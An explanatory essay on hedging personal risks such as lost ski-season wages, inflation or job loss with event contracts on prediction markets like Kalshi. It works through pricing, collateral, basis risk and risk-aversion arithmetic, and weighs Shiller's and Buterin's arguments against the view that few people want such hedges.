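# Hedging personal risks on real-money prediction markets, and why small hedging markets are hard to run

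## How an event contract can offset a personal loss

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts. An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A speculator buys one because they think the event is more likely than the price implies. Someone the event would hurt can buy one to offset the loss. This is a hedge, a position that pays when something else its holder has or depends on loses value. Companies have long hedged the prices of grain, oil and currencies. Event contracts might let ordinary people do the same with much smaller sums, such as a few weeks' wages or the cost of a rained-out trip.

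The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, oversees the exchanges that list event contracts. It approved its first prediction market, HedgeStreet, in 2004. Trading on these exchanges passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The largest of them is Kalshi. According to Fortune (2024), its co-founder Tarek Mansour got the idea from commodity futures, wondering why people could not trade the event itself. The CFTC let Kalshi start in late 2020 with a short list of questions, such as whether it would rain in New York the next day. Kalshi says its long-term aim is to let individuals hedge everyday risks.

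### The contract and its price

Kalbag, Hinkle and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide from the law firm Dechert. An exchange lists a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on 15 March. One trader takes the "yes" side for $0.75, and another takes the "no" side for $0.25. If 10 inches fall, the "yes" holder collects $1 and the "no" holder gets nothing. If only 7 inches fall, the "no" holder collects the $1. Event contracts usually pay all or nothing like this, but they can also pay on a sliding scale. For example, if a contract pays according to the share of January days with at least an inch of snow, and 7 of the 31 days qualify, one side gets about $0.23 and the other about $0.77.

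The price of a yes-or-no contract is also a rough estimate of the event's probability. If heavy snow has a 75% chance, a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth $0.75 on average. A trader who thinks the chance is 80% will buy at $0.75, expecting to make five cents per contract, and that buying pushes the price up. *How event contracts work*, a guide for customers by the broker Robinhood, treats a price of $0.70 as a chance of roughly 70%.

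A contract's price is only a rough estimate of the event's probability. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of Kalshi's inflation contracts, lists other influences on price: compensation for bearing risk, differences of opinion, trading fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, a shortage of offers, and outdated quotes. Even so, the best-known economic markets have forecast well. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's prices with surveys and with forecasts drawn from older financial markets. On the day before each meeting of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, Kalshi's prices pointed to the right interest-rate decision every time, according to Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026). That is good evidence about closely watched markets just before the event, but much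 weaker evidence about the sort of market a hedger might need, such as one on a single ski resort two months before the season.

### How a trade works

Traders buy and sell through an order book, a list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the best offer to buy "yes" is $0.71 and the best offer to sell it is $0.74. A trader who wants to buy a "yes" contract immediately pays $0.74, and one who wants to sell immediately receives $0.71. The three-cent difference is the bid-ask spread. The same list also covers "no" contracts, because a "yes" and a "no" are together worth $1, so an offer to buy "yes" at $0.71 is also an offer to sell "no" at $0.29.

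A buyer may not be able to get enough contracts at the listed price. In Kalshi's example, sellers offer only 5,010 contracts at $0.74, so a buyer who wants 6,000 has to pay more for the other 990 or post an offer that others may not accept. Fortune notes that people on these exchanges bet against one another, not against the house, and can close out a position early. To do so, they need someone willing to trade with them at that moment.

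US rules require individuals who trade and clear directly on an exchange to post full collateral, which means each side deposits its largest possible loss at the time of the trade. In the snow example, the deposits of $0.75 and $0.25 cover the full $1 payout, so the winner doesn't depend on the loser's ability to pay later. The drawback for hedgers is that they can't use the money until the contract ends or they sell it.

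Kalshi asked the CFTC in September 2026 to relax the rule that traders pay the full amount up front. The request excludes contracts on sport, culture and what public figures will mention (Hoffman, 2026, *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*). It also covers only a few large traders (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*), so someone hedging a month's wages would still pay everything up front.

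The last step is settlement, when the contract's written terms and the data source they name determine whether it pays. Kalshi settles some of its weather contracts using figures from The Weather Company, under a partnership described in August in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026). The terms are worth reading carefully because they can exclude some causes of a loss. Fortune (2026) reported on a contract that pays if more than half of the flights at New York's JFK airport are cancelled on two particular days. If the cause is a bomb threat, a cyberattack or a laser incident, Kalshi refunds the stakes instead. A traveller stranded by a cyberattack would get the purchase price back but nothing towards a hotel.

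### Bets, hedges and insurance policies

A bet, a hedge and an insurance policy differ in whether the buyer stands to lose from the event and whether the buyer must prove a loss to get paid. A bettor doesn't stand to lose from the event and doesn't have to prove a loss. A hedger does stand to lose, but doesn't have to prove it. The holder of an ordinary insurance policy stands to lose and must also prove the loss, for example with a repair bill or a doctor's letter.

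The same contract can be a hedge for one buyer and a bet for another. The JFK contract exists because a firm hosting a conference in New York asked for it. The firm paid $12,000 for this hedge, and the trading company Susquehanna agreed to pay out $3 million if the mass cancellation happened. If someone with no plans to fly bought the same contract, it would be a bet, but the exchange's records of the two trades would look alike.

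Some products can blur the line between hedging and betting. In November 2026 Kalshi opened a consumer page called Kalshi Cover, where users choose a concert and a maximum payout in case it is cancelled or postponed. The page includes the question "Which show are you seeing?", but buyers apparently do not need a ticket (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer 'Insurance' Business With Kalshi Cover*). A fan who has paid for trains and a hotel is therefore hedging, while someone who has only heard that the singer is ill is betting. Neither is buying insurance in the ordinary sense, even if the page makes it look that way.

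An event contract pays without proof of loss, so the holder files no claim form and no adjuster disputes the size of the loss. In exchange, the holder accepts basis risk, the chance that the contract pays when there is no loss or fails to pay when there is one.

### A worked example: the ski worker

Suppose a seasonal worker at a ski resort will lose $2,000 in wages if the mountain opens late. The chance of a late opening is 0.20, and a contract that pays $1 if the mountain opens late costs $0.22. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the problem is real. After a dismal snow season in the Rockies, skier visits at Vail's mountains fell 15% and ski-school revenue fell 12%, according to Semafor's *Vail Resorts’ CEO Rob Katz says he won’t hedge the weather*.

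The worker buys 2,000 contracts for $440. If the mountain opens on time, the contracts expire worthless. If it opens late, they pay $2,000, which replaces the worker's lost wages. Either way, the worker is down $440. Without the hedge, the worker would lose nothing in most years and $2,000 in a bad one, an expected loss of 0.20 × $2,000 = $400. The hedge therefore costs $40 more on average than going without. The loading, the percentage by which the price of protection exceeds its average payout, is $40 / $400 = 10%.

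The number of contracts matters a good deal:

| Contracts bought | Cost | Result if the mountain opens on time | Result if it opens late | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | −$2,000 | −$400 |
| 1,000 | $220 | −$220 | −$1,220 | −$420 |
| 2,000 | $440 | −$440 | −$440 | −$440 |
| 4,000 | $880 | −$880 | +$1,120 | −$480 |

Buying 1,000 contracts covers half of the worker's loss. Buying 4,000 leaves the worker ahead if the snow fails, and the second 2,000 are a bet on a late opening. In general, let *L* be the loss, *p* the probability of the event, *q* the price of a contract and *N* the number bought. The result is −*Nq* if the event does not happen and −*L* + *N*(1 − *q*) if it does. The two are equal when *N* = *L*, which means buying one contract paying $1 for each dollar at risk. The average result is −*pL* − *N*(*q* − *p*), so each contract costs the worker an average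 of *q* − *p*, or two cents in this example.

Someone has to take the other side of the 2,000 contracts by depositing $1,560, which together with the worker's $440 makes up the $2,000 payout. That person expects to earn the $40 that the worker expects to give up. Whether certainty is worth $40 depends on the worker, since one with savings might easily absorb a $2,000 loss in December while another would need that money for rent. The example also simplifies by assuming that there are no fees or spreads, that all 2,000 contracts are available at a single price, and that a late opening costs the worker exactly $2,000.

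Contracts much like this one exist. In autumn 2026 Kalshi listed "Mountain Opening" markets on when particular resorts would open. Gouker (2026) reproduced the company's sales pitch in *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge*, the 29 October issue of the newsletter The Event Horizon. The pitch's example customer was Adam Farr, who runs a property business in Big Sky, Montana, and had bought "no" on the resort opening before 22 November. Farr is a small business owner, not a wage earner, but the same logic applies, since "no" on an early opening is equivalent to "yes" on a late one. Gouker then tried a similar trade on Mt. Bachelor in Oregon, but found too few offers at good enough prices for the hedge to be much use.

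In a second small-business example, the research firm Four Pillars imagines an ice cream shop that loses $20,000 in a cool summer and buys 20,000 contracts at $0.30, which fixes its loss at $6,000 whatever the weather. The arithmetic is correct, but Four Pillars gives no separate probability for a cool summer, which readers need to judge whether $6,000 is a good price. The loading would be zero if the true probability were 0.30, but 20% if it were 0.25.

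### Personal risks that a contract could refer to

Late snow is one of many personal risks that people might hedge. The table lists the main kinds, each with an event that a contract could name.

| Risk | Someone exposed to it | What a contract could refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | An employee in a shrinking industry | The unemployment rate, or the weekly count of new jobless claims, rising above a set level |
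| Local weather | A ski worker, or a couple planning an outdoor wedding | Rainfall above a set amount at a chosen place and time |
| Living costs | A pensioner on a fixed income | The official monthly inflation figure coming in above a set level |
| Interest rates | A borrower with a variable-rate mortgage | The Federal Reserve raising its rate at a named meeting |
| House prices | A household that must sell next year | A published price index for a city falling below a set level |
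| Election result | A worker on a programme that one party has promised to end | That party winning the presidency or control of Congress |
| Policy change | An employee of a firm that lives on imports | A named tariff taking effect by a set date |

Several of these are already available. River Markets, a vendor of trading tools, lists contracts that settle on releases including Federal Reserve decisions, inflation, unemployment and initial jobless claims. Kalshi has offered contracts on the presidency and on control of Congress.

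Weather contracts have come closest to matching an individual's risk. Users can now ask Kalshi for a contract on an area as small as a square kilometre, according to CDC Gaming's *Kalshi goes hyperlocal with on-demand weather and concert cancellation trades* (2026). At launch, the service covered only rainfall in the contiguous United States. Market makers, traders who stand ready to buy and sell, quote a price for each request, according to Gouker's *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (2026). The contracts in the other rows are less specific to the individual. The unemployment rate, for example, covers a whole country and can fall in the same month that a particular employee loses their job.

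Supporters of this kind of hedging think event contracts could protect people against losses that ordinary insurance does not cover. Doubters say few people want the protection, even where it would work. The harshest critics think these markets add more risk to people's lives than they remove. They disagree about how closely a payout matches a person's loss, whether some traders know too much or can tamper with the event, what a small hedge costs and who will sell it, how the law classifies the contract, and what people did once they could buy one.

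## The case for hedging personal risks on prediction markets

### Securities that pay in one state of the world

The theory behind event contracts is older than the exchanges that list them. In 1952 the economist Kenneth Arrow presented a paper in Paris on how an economy can divide up its risks. The English version, *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* (Arrow, 1964), describes a security that pays one unit of money if a particular state of the world occurs and nothing otherwise. A state of the world is a complete account of how everything uncertain turns out, such as late snow with low inflation and a new governor. An event contract is coarser because it covers many states. A contract that pays if the mountain opens late does so regardless of inflation or who wins the election.

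Arrow proved that trading can reach any efficient division of risk if people dislike risk, there is a competitive market in one such security for every possible state, and money is suitably distributed at the start. A division is efficient if no other would make everyone better off.

The proof also shows why payouts in money are enough. In principle, people could trade every good separately for each state, such as bread to be delivered only if it snows. With *S* states and *C* goods, that would take *S* × *C* markets. In Arrow's scheme, people instead buy securities that pay money in the states where they will need it, wait to see which state occurs, and then shop as usual. That takes only *S* + *C* markets, so 50 states and 1,000 goods require 1,050 markets instead of 50,000. A set of one security for each state must cost exactly one unit of money, because exactly one security in the set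 will pay. The "yes" and "no" sides of an event contract are together worth $1 for the same reason.

Suppose a late opening costs the ski worker $2,000 in wages but brings a worker at a nearby golf course $2,000 in extra shifts. The chance of a late opening is still 0.20. The golf worker sells the ski worker 2,000 contracts at $0.20 each. The ski worker is then $400 down whether the snow comes or not, and the golf worker is $400 up either way. The gain is that both have got rid of their risk, and on average neither has paid the other anything for it.

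No exchange could list a complete set of Arrow's securities, because just ten yes-or-no events combine into 1,024 states. In Arrow's model, traders also know in advance what each good will cost in each state, so someone who buys a security that pays $2,000 if the winter is snowless knows what the money will buy. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much a single contract on a single resort would help. Supporters draw from it the looser conclusion that people are carrying risks that others could carry more cheaply, and that each useful new contract lets them pass on a few more.

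### Wages and houses

Robert Shiller, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel Prize, found almost no markets for the risks that matter most to households. His paper *Institutions for Managing Risks to Living Standards* restates the argument of his 1993 book *Macro Markets* and estimates that Americans owned $114 trillion in assets in 1996, counting human capital, the present value of future earnings from work. Human capital made up 73.7% of the total, financial assets 16.2% and real estate 7.9%. Only the financial assets had well-developed markets in which people could hedge.

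Shiller warned that his estimate had a considerable margin of error. He calculated the total by dividing national income by the gap between a discount rate of 11.9% and a growth rate of 6.0%, then subtracted the other assets to get human capital. But his conclusion holds even if the estimate is off by a fair amount. Raising the discount rate by one percentage point cuts the total to about $97 trillion, and human capital is still 69% of it.

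Real estate makes up most of the savings of many older people, even though it looks minor in those figures. Shiller cited a finding that in 1991 the median American family headed by someone aged 65 to 69 had $50,000 in home equity and only $7,428 in financial assets. Such a family could insure its house against fire but had no practical way to protect itself against a fall in local house prices.

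Existing securities can be a poor hedge for these risks. Someone worried about wages might bet against their own country's stock market, expecting shares and wages to fall together. But Shiller cited an estimate that the two had moved slightly in opposite directions in the United States, in which case the bet would increase the person's risk. He concluded that it is much better to write contracts directly on the risk in question, and the main attraction of event contracts is that they can do this.

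*Macro Markets* proposed long-term claims on the incomes of whole countries. Shiller also wanted futures contracts on regional house-price indexes, so that homeowners could take a position that gains when local prices fall. Both would settle on an average, so one person's behaviour would barely affect the payout. Shiller therefore thought that moral hazard, the change in people's behaviour when they are protected, was probably not a severe problem. For example, someone who holds a contract on average wages still has reason to work.

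In *The New Financial Order* (2003), Shiller turned the idea into a product for individuals, which he called livelihood insurance. *Toward Livelihood Insurance*, a University of Chicago Legal Forum article on why nobody sells it, retells his example of a biochemist deciding whether to specialise in recombinant DNA, a field that might collapse after she has spent years training for it. Shiller's policy would pay 50% of the fall in the average income of people who had started out in the field, once that average dropped below a set level for any reason. The average would include people who had since left for other work, so the policy would pay little if their skills transferred easily to another field.

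Shiller wanted to pay only policyholders who had lost income themselves. *Toward Livelihood Insurance* drops that condition, so an exchange could list the policy as a security. Its example pays one dollar for every dollar that restaurant workers' average income falls below 90% of its 2023 level. If the average falls from $25,000 to $20,000, the security pays $2,500. A worker could come close to this with ordinary yes-or-no contracts by buying $500 of cover at each of five thresholds: average income at or below $22,000, $21,500, $21,000, $20,500 and $20,000. Arrow made the same point more generally when he wrote that any security is a bundle of elementary ones.

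The article uses the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that such an imprecise hedge can still be useful. The pandemic hurt most restaurants at once, so an insurer would have learned little by inspecting each one, and a payout tied to the industry's income would have reached most of the people who needed it. It would also have paid a few workers who had moved to better jobs. The article treats this waste as acceptable because tying payouts to each person's loss would require paying for checks and would give people a reason to let the loss happen.

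That argument works for losses that hit a whole occupation. It is weaker for an employee who loses a job while the rest of the trade does well, and much of the risk to household incomes is of this kind. Money and Banking's *Financial Innovation and Risk Management* (2014) called large groups of people with unrelated risks seemingly perfect candidates for an insurance pool, but noted that livelihood insurance was not readily available. An event contract on average wages would not cover these individual losses. It would also cover only a short part of a career. If recombinant DNA fails this year, a one-year contract makes up for this year's lost income, but next year's contract will start from the new, lower level.

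Shiller and others later tried to start markets in house prices, but few people used them. Shiller (2007), in *Risk Management for Households*, did not take this as proof that people didn't want protection. He thought designers should respond to each failure by reworking the details, since nobody understands well enough why some financial products catch on. This is reasonable advice for an inventor, but blaming every failure on the design means that low use can never count as evidence of low demand.

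In 2008 Arrow, Shiller and 20 other scholars urged American regulators to allow small prediction markets run by universities, government agencies and firms. They were mainly interested in forecasts. They thought the markets would also create some opportunities to share risk more efficiently, though low stakes would limit this use, and that small markets could show whether larger ones would work. They suggested capping deposits at perhaps $2,000 per person per year. At $0.22 a contract, that buys about $9,000 of cover, which is plenty for the ski worker but not for someone who could lose a whole year's pay.

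The companies that now run such markets make the argument with fewer reservations. Quintenz (2026), in *Former CFTC Commissioner*, wrote that prediction markets give small businesses the tools that Wall Street has used for years. Brian Quintenz served on the CFTC until 2021 and now advises Kalshi and sits on its board. His example is the small business of Tim Arrowsmith, a goat herder in Northern California whose labour costs would more than triple after a state wage exemption expired on 30 June. According to Quintenz, no insurer would cover the risk and no futures contract existed for it. Arrowsmith paid $50,000 for a Kalshi contract that would pay $500,000 if the state had not fixed the rule by 1 October. An employee whose job depends on a law or a tariff has the same kind of problem on a smaller scale.

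### Buterin's basket of living costs

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, set out the most ambitious recent version of the case in a post on X in February 2026. He is not a neutral observer, since he had invested in Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026). But he thought prediction markets had drifted towards sports betting and short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices, and he wanted them to turn to hedging.

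His plan would start with someone publishing "price indices on all major categories of goods and services that people buy", according to the post as quoted in Gizmodo's *Ethereum Creator Starting to Think This Whole Prediction Market Thing Might be Gambling*. The same physical good or service would count as a different category in each region, so rent in Lagos and rent in Lyon would have separate indices. Prediction markets would then open on every index.

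Few people would want to choose among thousands of such markets, so Buterin would have software do it. Each person or business would run a local language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with information about its user's spending. The model would assemble a basket of contracts to match "N days of that user's expected future expenses".

Suppose a household expects to spend $60 a day: $25 on rent, $20 on food and $15 on transport. A 30-day basket would cost about $1,800 at today's prices. If food prices then rose by 10% and nothing else changed, 30 days of expenses would come to $1,860, and the basket would pay that amount. It would cover the household's 30 days of expenses however the dollar's value changed. These figures are invented and leave out any charge for the protection.

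The last part of Buterin's plan is to have people pay for contracts and receive their winnings in an asset they would be glad to hold anyway, such as interest-bearing dollars, digital tokens that represent company shares, or ether, Ethereum's own currency. On an exchange that requires full collateral and pays no interest, both sides give up whatever their deposits could have earned elsewhere. The ski worker's trade ties up $2,000 in all. If it lasts three months and safe savings pay 4% a year, the two sides together lose $20 in interest, on top of the $40 loading. Buterin had already called markets that pay no interest "very unappealing for hedging" in 2025, as The Block reported.

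If people could keep their savings in shares or ether and buy baskets when they wanted stability, Buterin wrote, "We do not need fiat currency at all!" Fiat currency is ordinary government money. Gizmodo took replacing it to be the plan's real purpose, because most stablecoins, the cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, are tied to the US dollar, and Buterin dislikes that dependence.

The hedging idea doesn't depend on the monetary one. A pensioner could use a basket priced in dollars, and would probably find it easier to understand. Finding sellers is the harder problem, because every basket needs people who will promise to pay more when prices rise, for each region and category. A landlord is a natural seller of protection against higher rents, because higher rents bring in the money to pay the claims. It is less obvious who would want to sell protection against higher bus fares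 in one town.

### Hedgers as paying customers

Buterin's post also argues that a prediction market depends on people who are willing to keep losing money. Before fees, one trader's profit is another's loss, and skilled traders will stay only if they make money. MyToken's *Ethereum Co-Founder Warns Prediction Markets Are Sliding into "Corposlop"* summarises the three groups Buterin thought might accept these losses or keep trading despite them. Naive traders lose because their opinions are wrong. "Info buyers" deliberately lose money by funding an automated market maker so that they can learn something they want to know from other people's trades. Hedgers lose a little on average in return for protection.

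Today's markets rely mostly on naive traders. Buterin saw nothing immoral in taking their money, but thought there was something "cursed" about relying on it, because a platform that depends on bad opinions has a reason to attract and encourage them. Info buyers could also fund markets, but anyone can read a public market price, so each buyer would rather let another pay. Hedgers pay for a smaller loss in their own bad year, a benefit nobody else can enjoy for free. If they supplied the money, Buterin argued, "both sides of the equation are likely to be long-term happy".

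His example was an investor who owns shares in biotechnology companies, expects one election result to hurt them, and buys contracts on that result. Van Haaster explains in *Vitalik Buterin Warns Prediction Markets' Focus on Sports and Crypto Comes at a Cost* that the trade can be worthwhile even if it loses slightly on average, because it makes the value of the investor's whole portfolio steadier. The same reasoning applies to the ski worker, who gives up $40 on average.

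The total of such payments depends on how many people share the risk. If 10,000 workers each bought the same hedge on the same event, they would offer traders an expected $400,000 a season. A hundred workers at one resort would offer $4,000, too little to pay anyone to study that resort's snow for long. Van Haaster describes the resulting trap, in which hedgers stay away until there are plenty of offers to trade against, but those offers depend partly on hedgers turning up. Buterin's argument is therefore strongest for risks that many people share, such as inflation or a national election, and weakest for the local risks where a contract would fit its holder most closely.

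### What removing a risk is worth

The calculation below tests whether hedgers should accept these small average losses, assuming that the contract pays exactly when the loss occurs. It adds two quantities to those in the ski worker's example. *W* is the worker's wealth, and *g* is relative risk aversion, which measures how much a person dislikes gambles over a given share of their wealth. Someone with *g* = 0 doesn't mind risk, and someone with *g* = 3 would give up about 1.5% of their wealth to avoid a coin flip that raises or lowers it by 10%.

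A loss *L* that happens with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*L*². By a standard approximation, the cost of bearing a risk is half its variance multiplied by *g*/*W*. Removing the whole risk is therefore worth about

½ × (*g*/*W*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × *L*²

to the person who bears it. This is on top of the expected loss *pL*, which a buyer pays back through the price of the contract. The extra charge for covering the whole loss is *rpL*, where *r* is the loading.

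Take *g* = 3, *W* = $24,000, *L* = $2,000, *p* = 0.20 and *r* = 10%. Removing the risk is worth ½ × (3/24,000) × 0.16 × 4,000,000 = $40. The loading is also $40, so at this level of wealth the ski worker would do equally well with or without the full hedge.

Partial cover does better. Let *U* be the part of the loss that the worker leaves unhedged. Covering one more dollar lowers the cost of risk by about (*g*/*W*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × *U*, and adds *rp* to the bill. The worker should keep buying until the two are equal, which happens when

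*U* = *rW* / (*g*(1 − *p*)).

The unhedged share of the loss is *rW* / (*g*(1 − *p*)*L*). For the ski worker, *U* is $1,000, so the best hedge covers half the loss. It removes $30 worth of risk for a loading of $20 and leaves the worker $10 better off.

If *U* is larger than *L*, the worker should buy nothing. So a hedge is worth buying only when the loss, as a share of wealth, exceeds *r* / (*g*(1 − *p*)). With these numbers the threshold is 0.10 / (3 × 0.80), or about 4% of wealth. The threshold is proportional to the loading, so at a loading of 50% it would be about 21% of wealth.

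The approximation is good for modest risks but understates the gain when a loss is large compared with wealth. The table therefore also gives an exact solution for a worker whose *g* stays at 3 at any level of wealth.

| Wealth | Loss as a share of wealth | Best cover (approximate) | Net gain (approximate) | Net gain (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 | 4% | $0 | $0 | Under $1 |
| $24,000 | 8% | $1,000 | $10 | $13 |
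| $12,000 | 17% | $1,500 | $45 | $60 |
| $6,000 | 33% | $1,750 | $122 | $196 |

The economist Jan Mossin proved in 1968 that if insurance is priced above the expected payout, with a markup proportional to the cover, a risk-averse buyer who weighs outcomes by their probabilities should always leave some of the loss uninsured.

The size of the loss matters most in these formulas, because the benefit of a full hedge grows with the square of the loss while the loading grows only in proportion to it. For the worker with $24,000, removing a $1,000 risk is worth $10 and costs $20 in loading, while removing a $4,000 risk is worth $160 and costs $80. Small losses are therefore seldom worth hedging. *Toward Livelihood Insurance* similarly advises people to insure only fairly large losses when the price is above the expected payout, and suggests that a policy that starts to pay after a 20% fall in a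 group's income might be reasonable.

This favours Shiller's version of the case. A restaurant worker who has the same $24,000 and faces the same odds and loading as the ski worker, but could lose $5,000 in income, gains about $160 from the best hedge, 16 times the ski worker's gain. Buterin's basket is less useful against everyday price changes. A 10% rise in food prices costs the household in the earlier example $60 a month, which is well below the threshold even if the rise lasts all year. A 10% rise in the price of everything the household buys would cost it nearly $2,200 over a year, enough for a hedge to begin to make sense.

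People dislike small losses, but a *g* much higher than 3 doesn't plausibly explain why. For the worker with $24,000 to find it worth hedging a $100 loss at this price, *g* would have to exceed 30, and someone that cautious would refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning any sum, however large. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this is a general problem. Suppose a person always weighs outcomes by their probabilities and their effect on total wealth. If that person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so the dislike of small losses must come from something else, perhaps the pain of losing itself. A small hedge may still bring some peace of mind, but this calculation doesn't include that benefit.

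The same square law explains why others can bear the worker's risk at a lower cost. Suppose 100 people, each with the worker's wealth and caution, take equal shares of the other side. Each then has $20 at stake, and bearing the risk costs them about $0.40 in total, compared with $40 for the worker alone. Nearly all of the $40 loading on a full hedge would be profit for them, so competition should push the loading down if enough people compete.

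### Households that cannot borrow

The value of *W* depends on what counts as a worker's wealth. If it includes all future wages, as in Shiller's estimate of national wealth, even a low-paid young worker may have a *W* of $600,000. Removing the $2,000 risk is then worth about $1.60, so paying a $40 loading to remove it makes no sense. This calculation depends on the worker being able to borrow. Someone with good credit can take out a loan after a bad winter and repay it over many years, with little effect on any one year.

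Many people can't do that, or can do it only at very high interest rates. For them, the relevant *W* is closer to what they can spend before more money comes in, which is their cash plus what they will earn this winter. If that comes to $6,000, the best hedge is worth about $196 to them. The case for personal hedging is therefore strongest for people who have few savings and poor access to credit, and who face a loss that would take a large part of a season's money.

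Those people are also the least able to pay in advance. The $6,000 in the calculation includes wages the worker has not yet earned, but the worker must pay for the contracts in the autumn. About 1,780 contracts at $0.22 each would cost $391. A worker with only $500 in the bank in October would have to choose between hedging against a bad December and keeping enough money for November.

Fuster and Willen, in *Insuring Consumption Using Income-Linked Assets*, studied a similar trade-off with a model of how households earn and spend over a lifetime. They compared assets like Shiller's, which pay more when the holder's income falls, with loans whose interest rate falls when the borrower's income does. Households in the model generally preferred the loans. These loans offer some protection against bad luck and also provide money early, when households that expect to earn more later are short of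 it. An event contract paid for in full up front also protects against bad luck, but it leaves the buyer with less money at the start. For a worker who cannot borrow, a lender that accepted lower payments after a snowless winter might be more useful than an exchange.

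## The case that few people want to hedge this way

Few people may buy a hedge even when it is worth its price. Whitaker and Mazlish (2024), in *Why prediction markets aren’t popular*, an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, argued that prediction markets were small because they lacked customers. Many enthusiasts at the time blamed the law, but Whitaker and Mazlish pointed out that American law already allowed most of these markets and that British law allowed even election betting. Even so, Betfair, a British betting exchange, had only a few dozen markets on elections and rarely offered any on economics or science.

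### Savers, gamblers and sharps

The essay sorts traders into three groups. One group, savers, wants its money to grow. Shares can make all their owners richer over time because companies earn profits, but an event contract only moves money from the loser to the winner, and the exchange takes a fee. An exchange could pay interest on deposits, but savers would still have no reason to prefer it to a bank.

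Gamblers want quick excitement. In late March 2024 people had bet only £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match already under way at a minor tournament in Naples. Even for the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the trading before the vote came in the final week.

Sharps are traders who profit from better analysis, and their profits come from other traders. A 1% advantage in a $1 billion market is worth $10 million, while a 10% advantage in a $50 million market is worth $5 million. In a very small market, research hardly pays, and the sharp still has an extra tax form to fill in. If a contract worth $0.60 costs $0.50, but $100 of buying pushes the price up to $0.60, the sharp earns only a few dollars.

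Whitaker and Mazlish treat hedging mainly as something sharps do to protect their other investments, whereas Buterin counted hedgers as a separate group of paying customers. The ski worker fits none of Whitaker and Mazlish's three groups (savers, gamblers and sharps), so the case against personal hedging needs the further claim that there are too few people like the ski worker to support a market.

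### Why sharps may refuse to trade with each other

Without savers and gamblers, sharps can trade only with one another, which the essay compares to a poker table full of champions. The no-trade theorem, proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982), is an extreme version of this. It assumes that traders dislike risk and have already shared out their risks as well as they can. They then receive private information, but agree on how to interpret evidence. Everyone knows that a trade must suit both sides, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. No trade then takes place, because each trader treats the other's willingness to trade as a warning.

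Their numerical example also works for a ski resort. Two traders, A and B, consider an even $1 bet. A would bet that the resort opens late, and B that it opens on time. A snow survey has five possible readings. The table gives the probability of each combination of reading and outcome.

| Survey reading | Late opening | Opening on time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
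| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

A cannot tell reading 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and B cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the true reading is 3. A knows only that it is 3 or 4, so A puts the chance of a late opening at two-thirds. B knows only that it is 2 or 3, so B puts the chance of an opening on time at two-thirds. If neither thinks about the other, both accept the bet.

Now suppose each trader considers why the other is willing to bet. At reading 1, B would know the reading and refuse, because a late opening would be four times as likely as an opening on time. So if A has narrowed the reading to 1 or 2 and B accepts, it must be 2, which favours B by three to one, and A should refuse. Similarly, A would refuse at reading 5, so if B has narrowed the reading to 4 or 5 and A accepts, it must be 4, which favours A by three to one, and B should refuse. The bet can then go ahead only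 at reading 3, where the two outcomes are equally likely. Both traders would take on risk for no expected gain, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn it down.

The theorem doesn't rule out hedging, because it assumes that traders have nothing left to insure, unlike a ski worker facing an unhedged $2,000 loss. Whitaker and Mazlish also call it an unrealistic limit case, since real traders make mistakes. It helps explain why a market of only experts might have little trading, but trading in a hedging market depends on how many hedgers take part.

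### What conventional finance already sells

Whitaker and Mazlish accept that hedgers can keep a zero-sum market going. In the options market, where people trade the right to buy or sell shares at a set price, one side expects a profit and the other gets money when it most needs it. But they argue that where an event contract might serve as a hedge, "the traditional finance system has usually created a better product."

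Their evidence came partly from Kalshi. Its three busiest markets in May 2024 were about the Federal Reserve's interest rate, which traders could already hedge with futures. Only ten Kalshi contracts had more than $100,000 in volume. They also argue that investors care more about market prices than about events. Someone who fears a new law can buy protection against a fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, whether the law or something else causes the fall.

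This argument is convincing for an investor with a portfolio of shares, but it doesn't help the ski worker, whose wages depend on snow at one resort. Shiller had already found that the stock market was a poor hedge even for wages in general.

Whitaker and Mazlish did not expect dramatic growth even if every legal barrier fell, but gamblers brought it. Ramsey and Gouker (2026) reported in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* that people traded nearly $5 billion on Kalshi over one football weekend in September 2026, 61% of it in parlays, which combine several bets into one. Volume overstates the money involved, because it counts long shots at their full payout. On a record $3.01 billion day that month, long-shot parlays made up 38% of the volume on stakes of only $4.1 million, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*.

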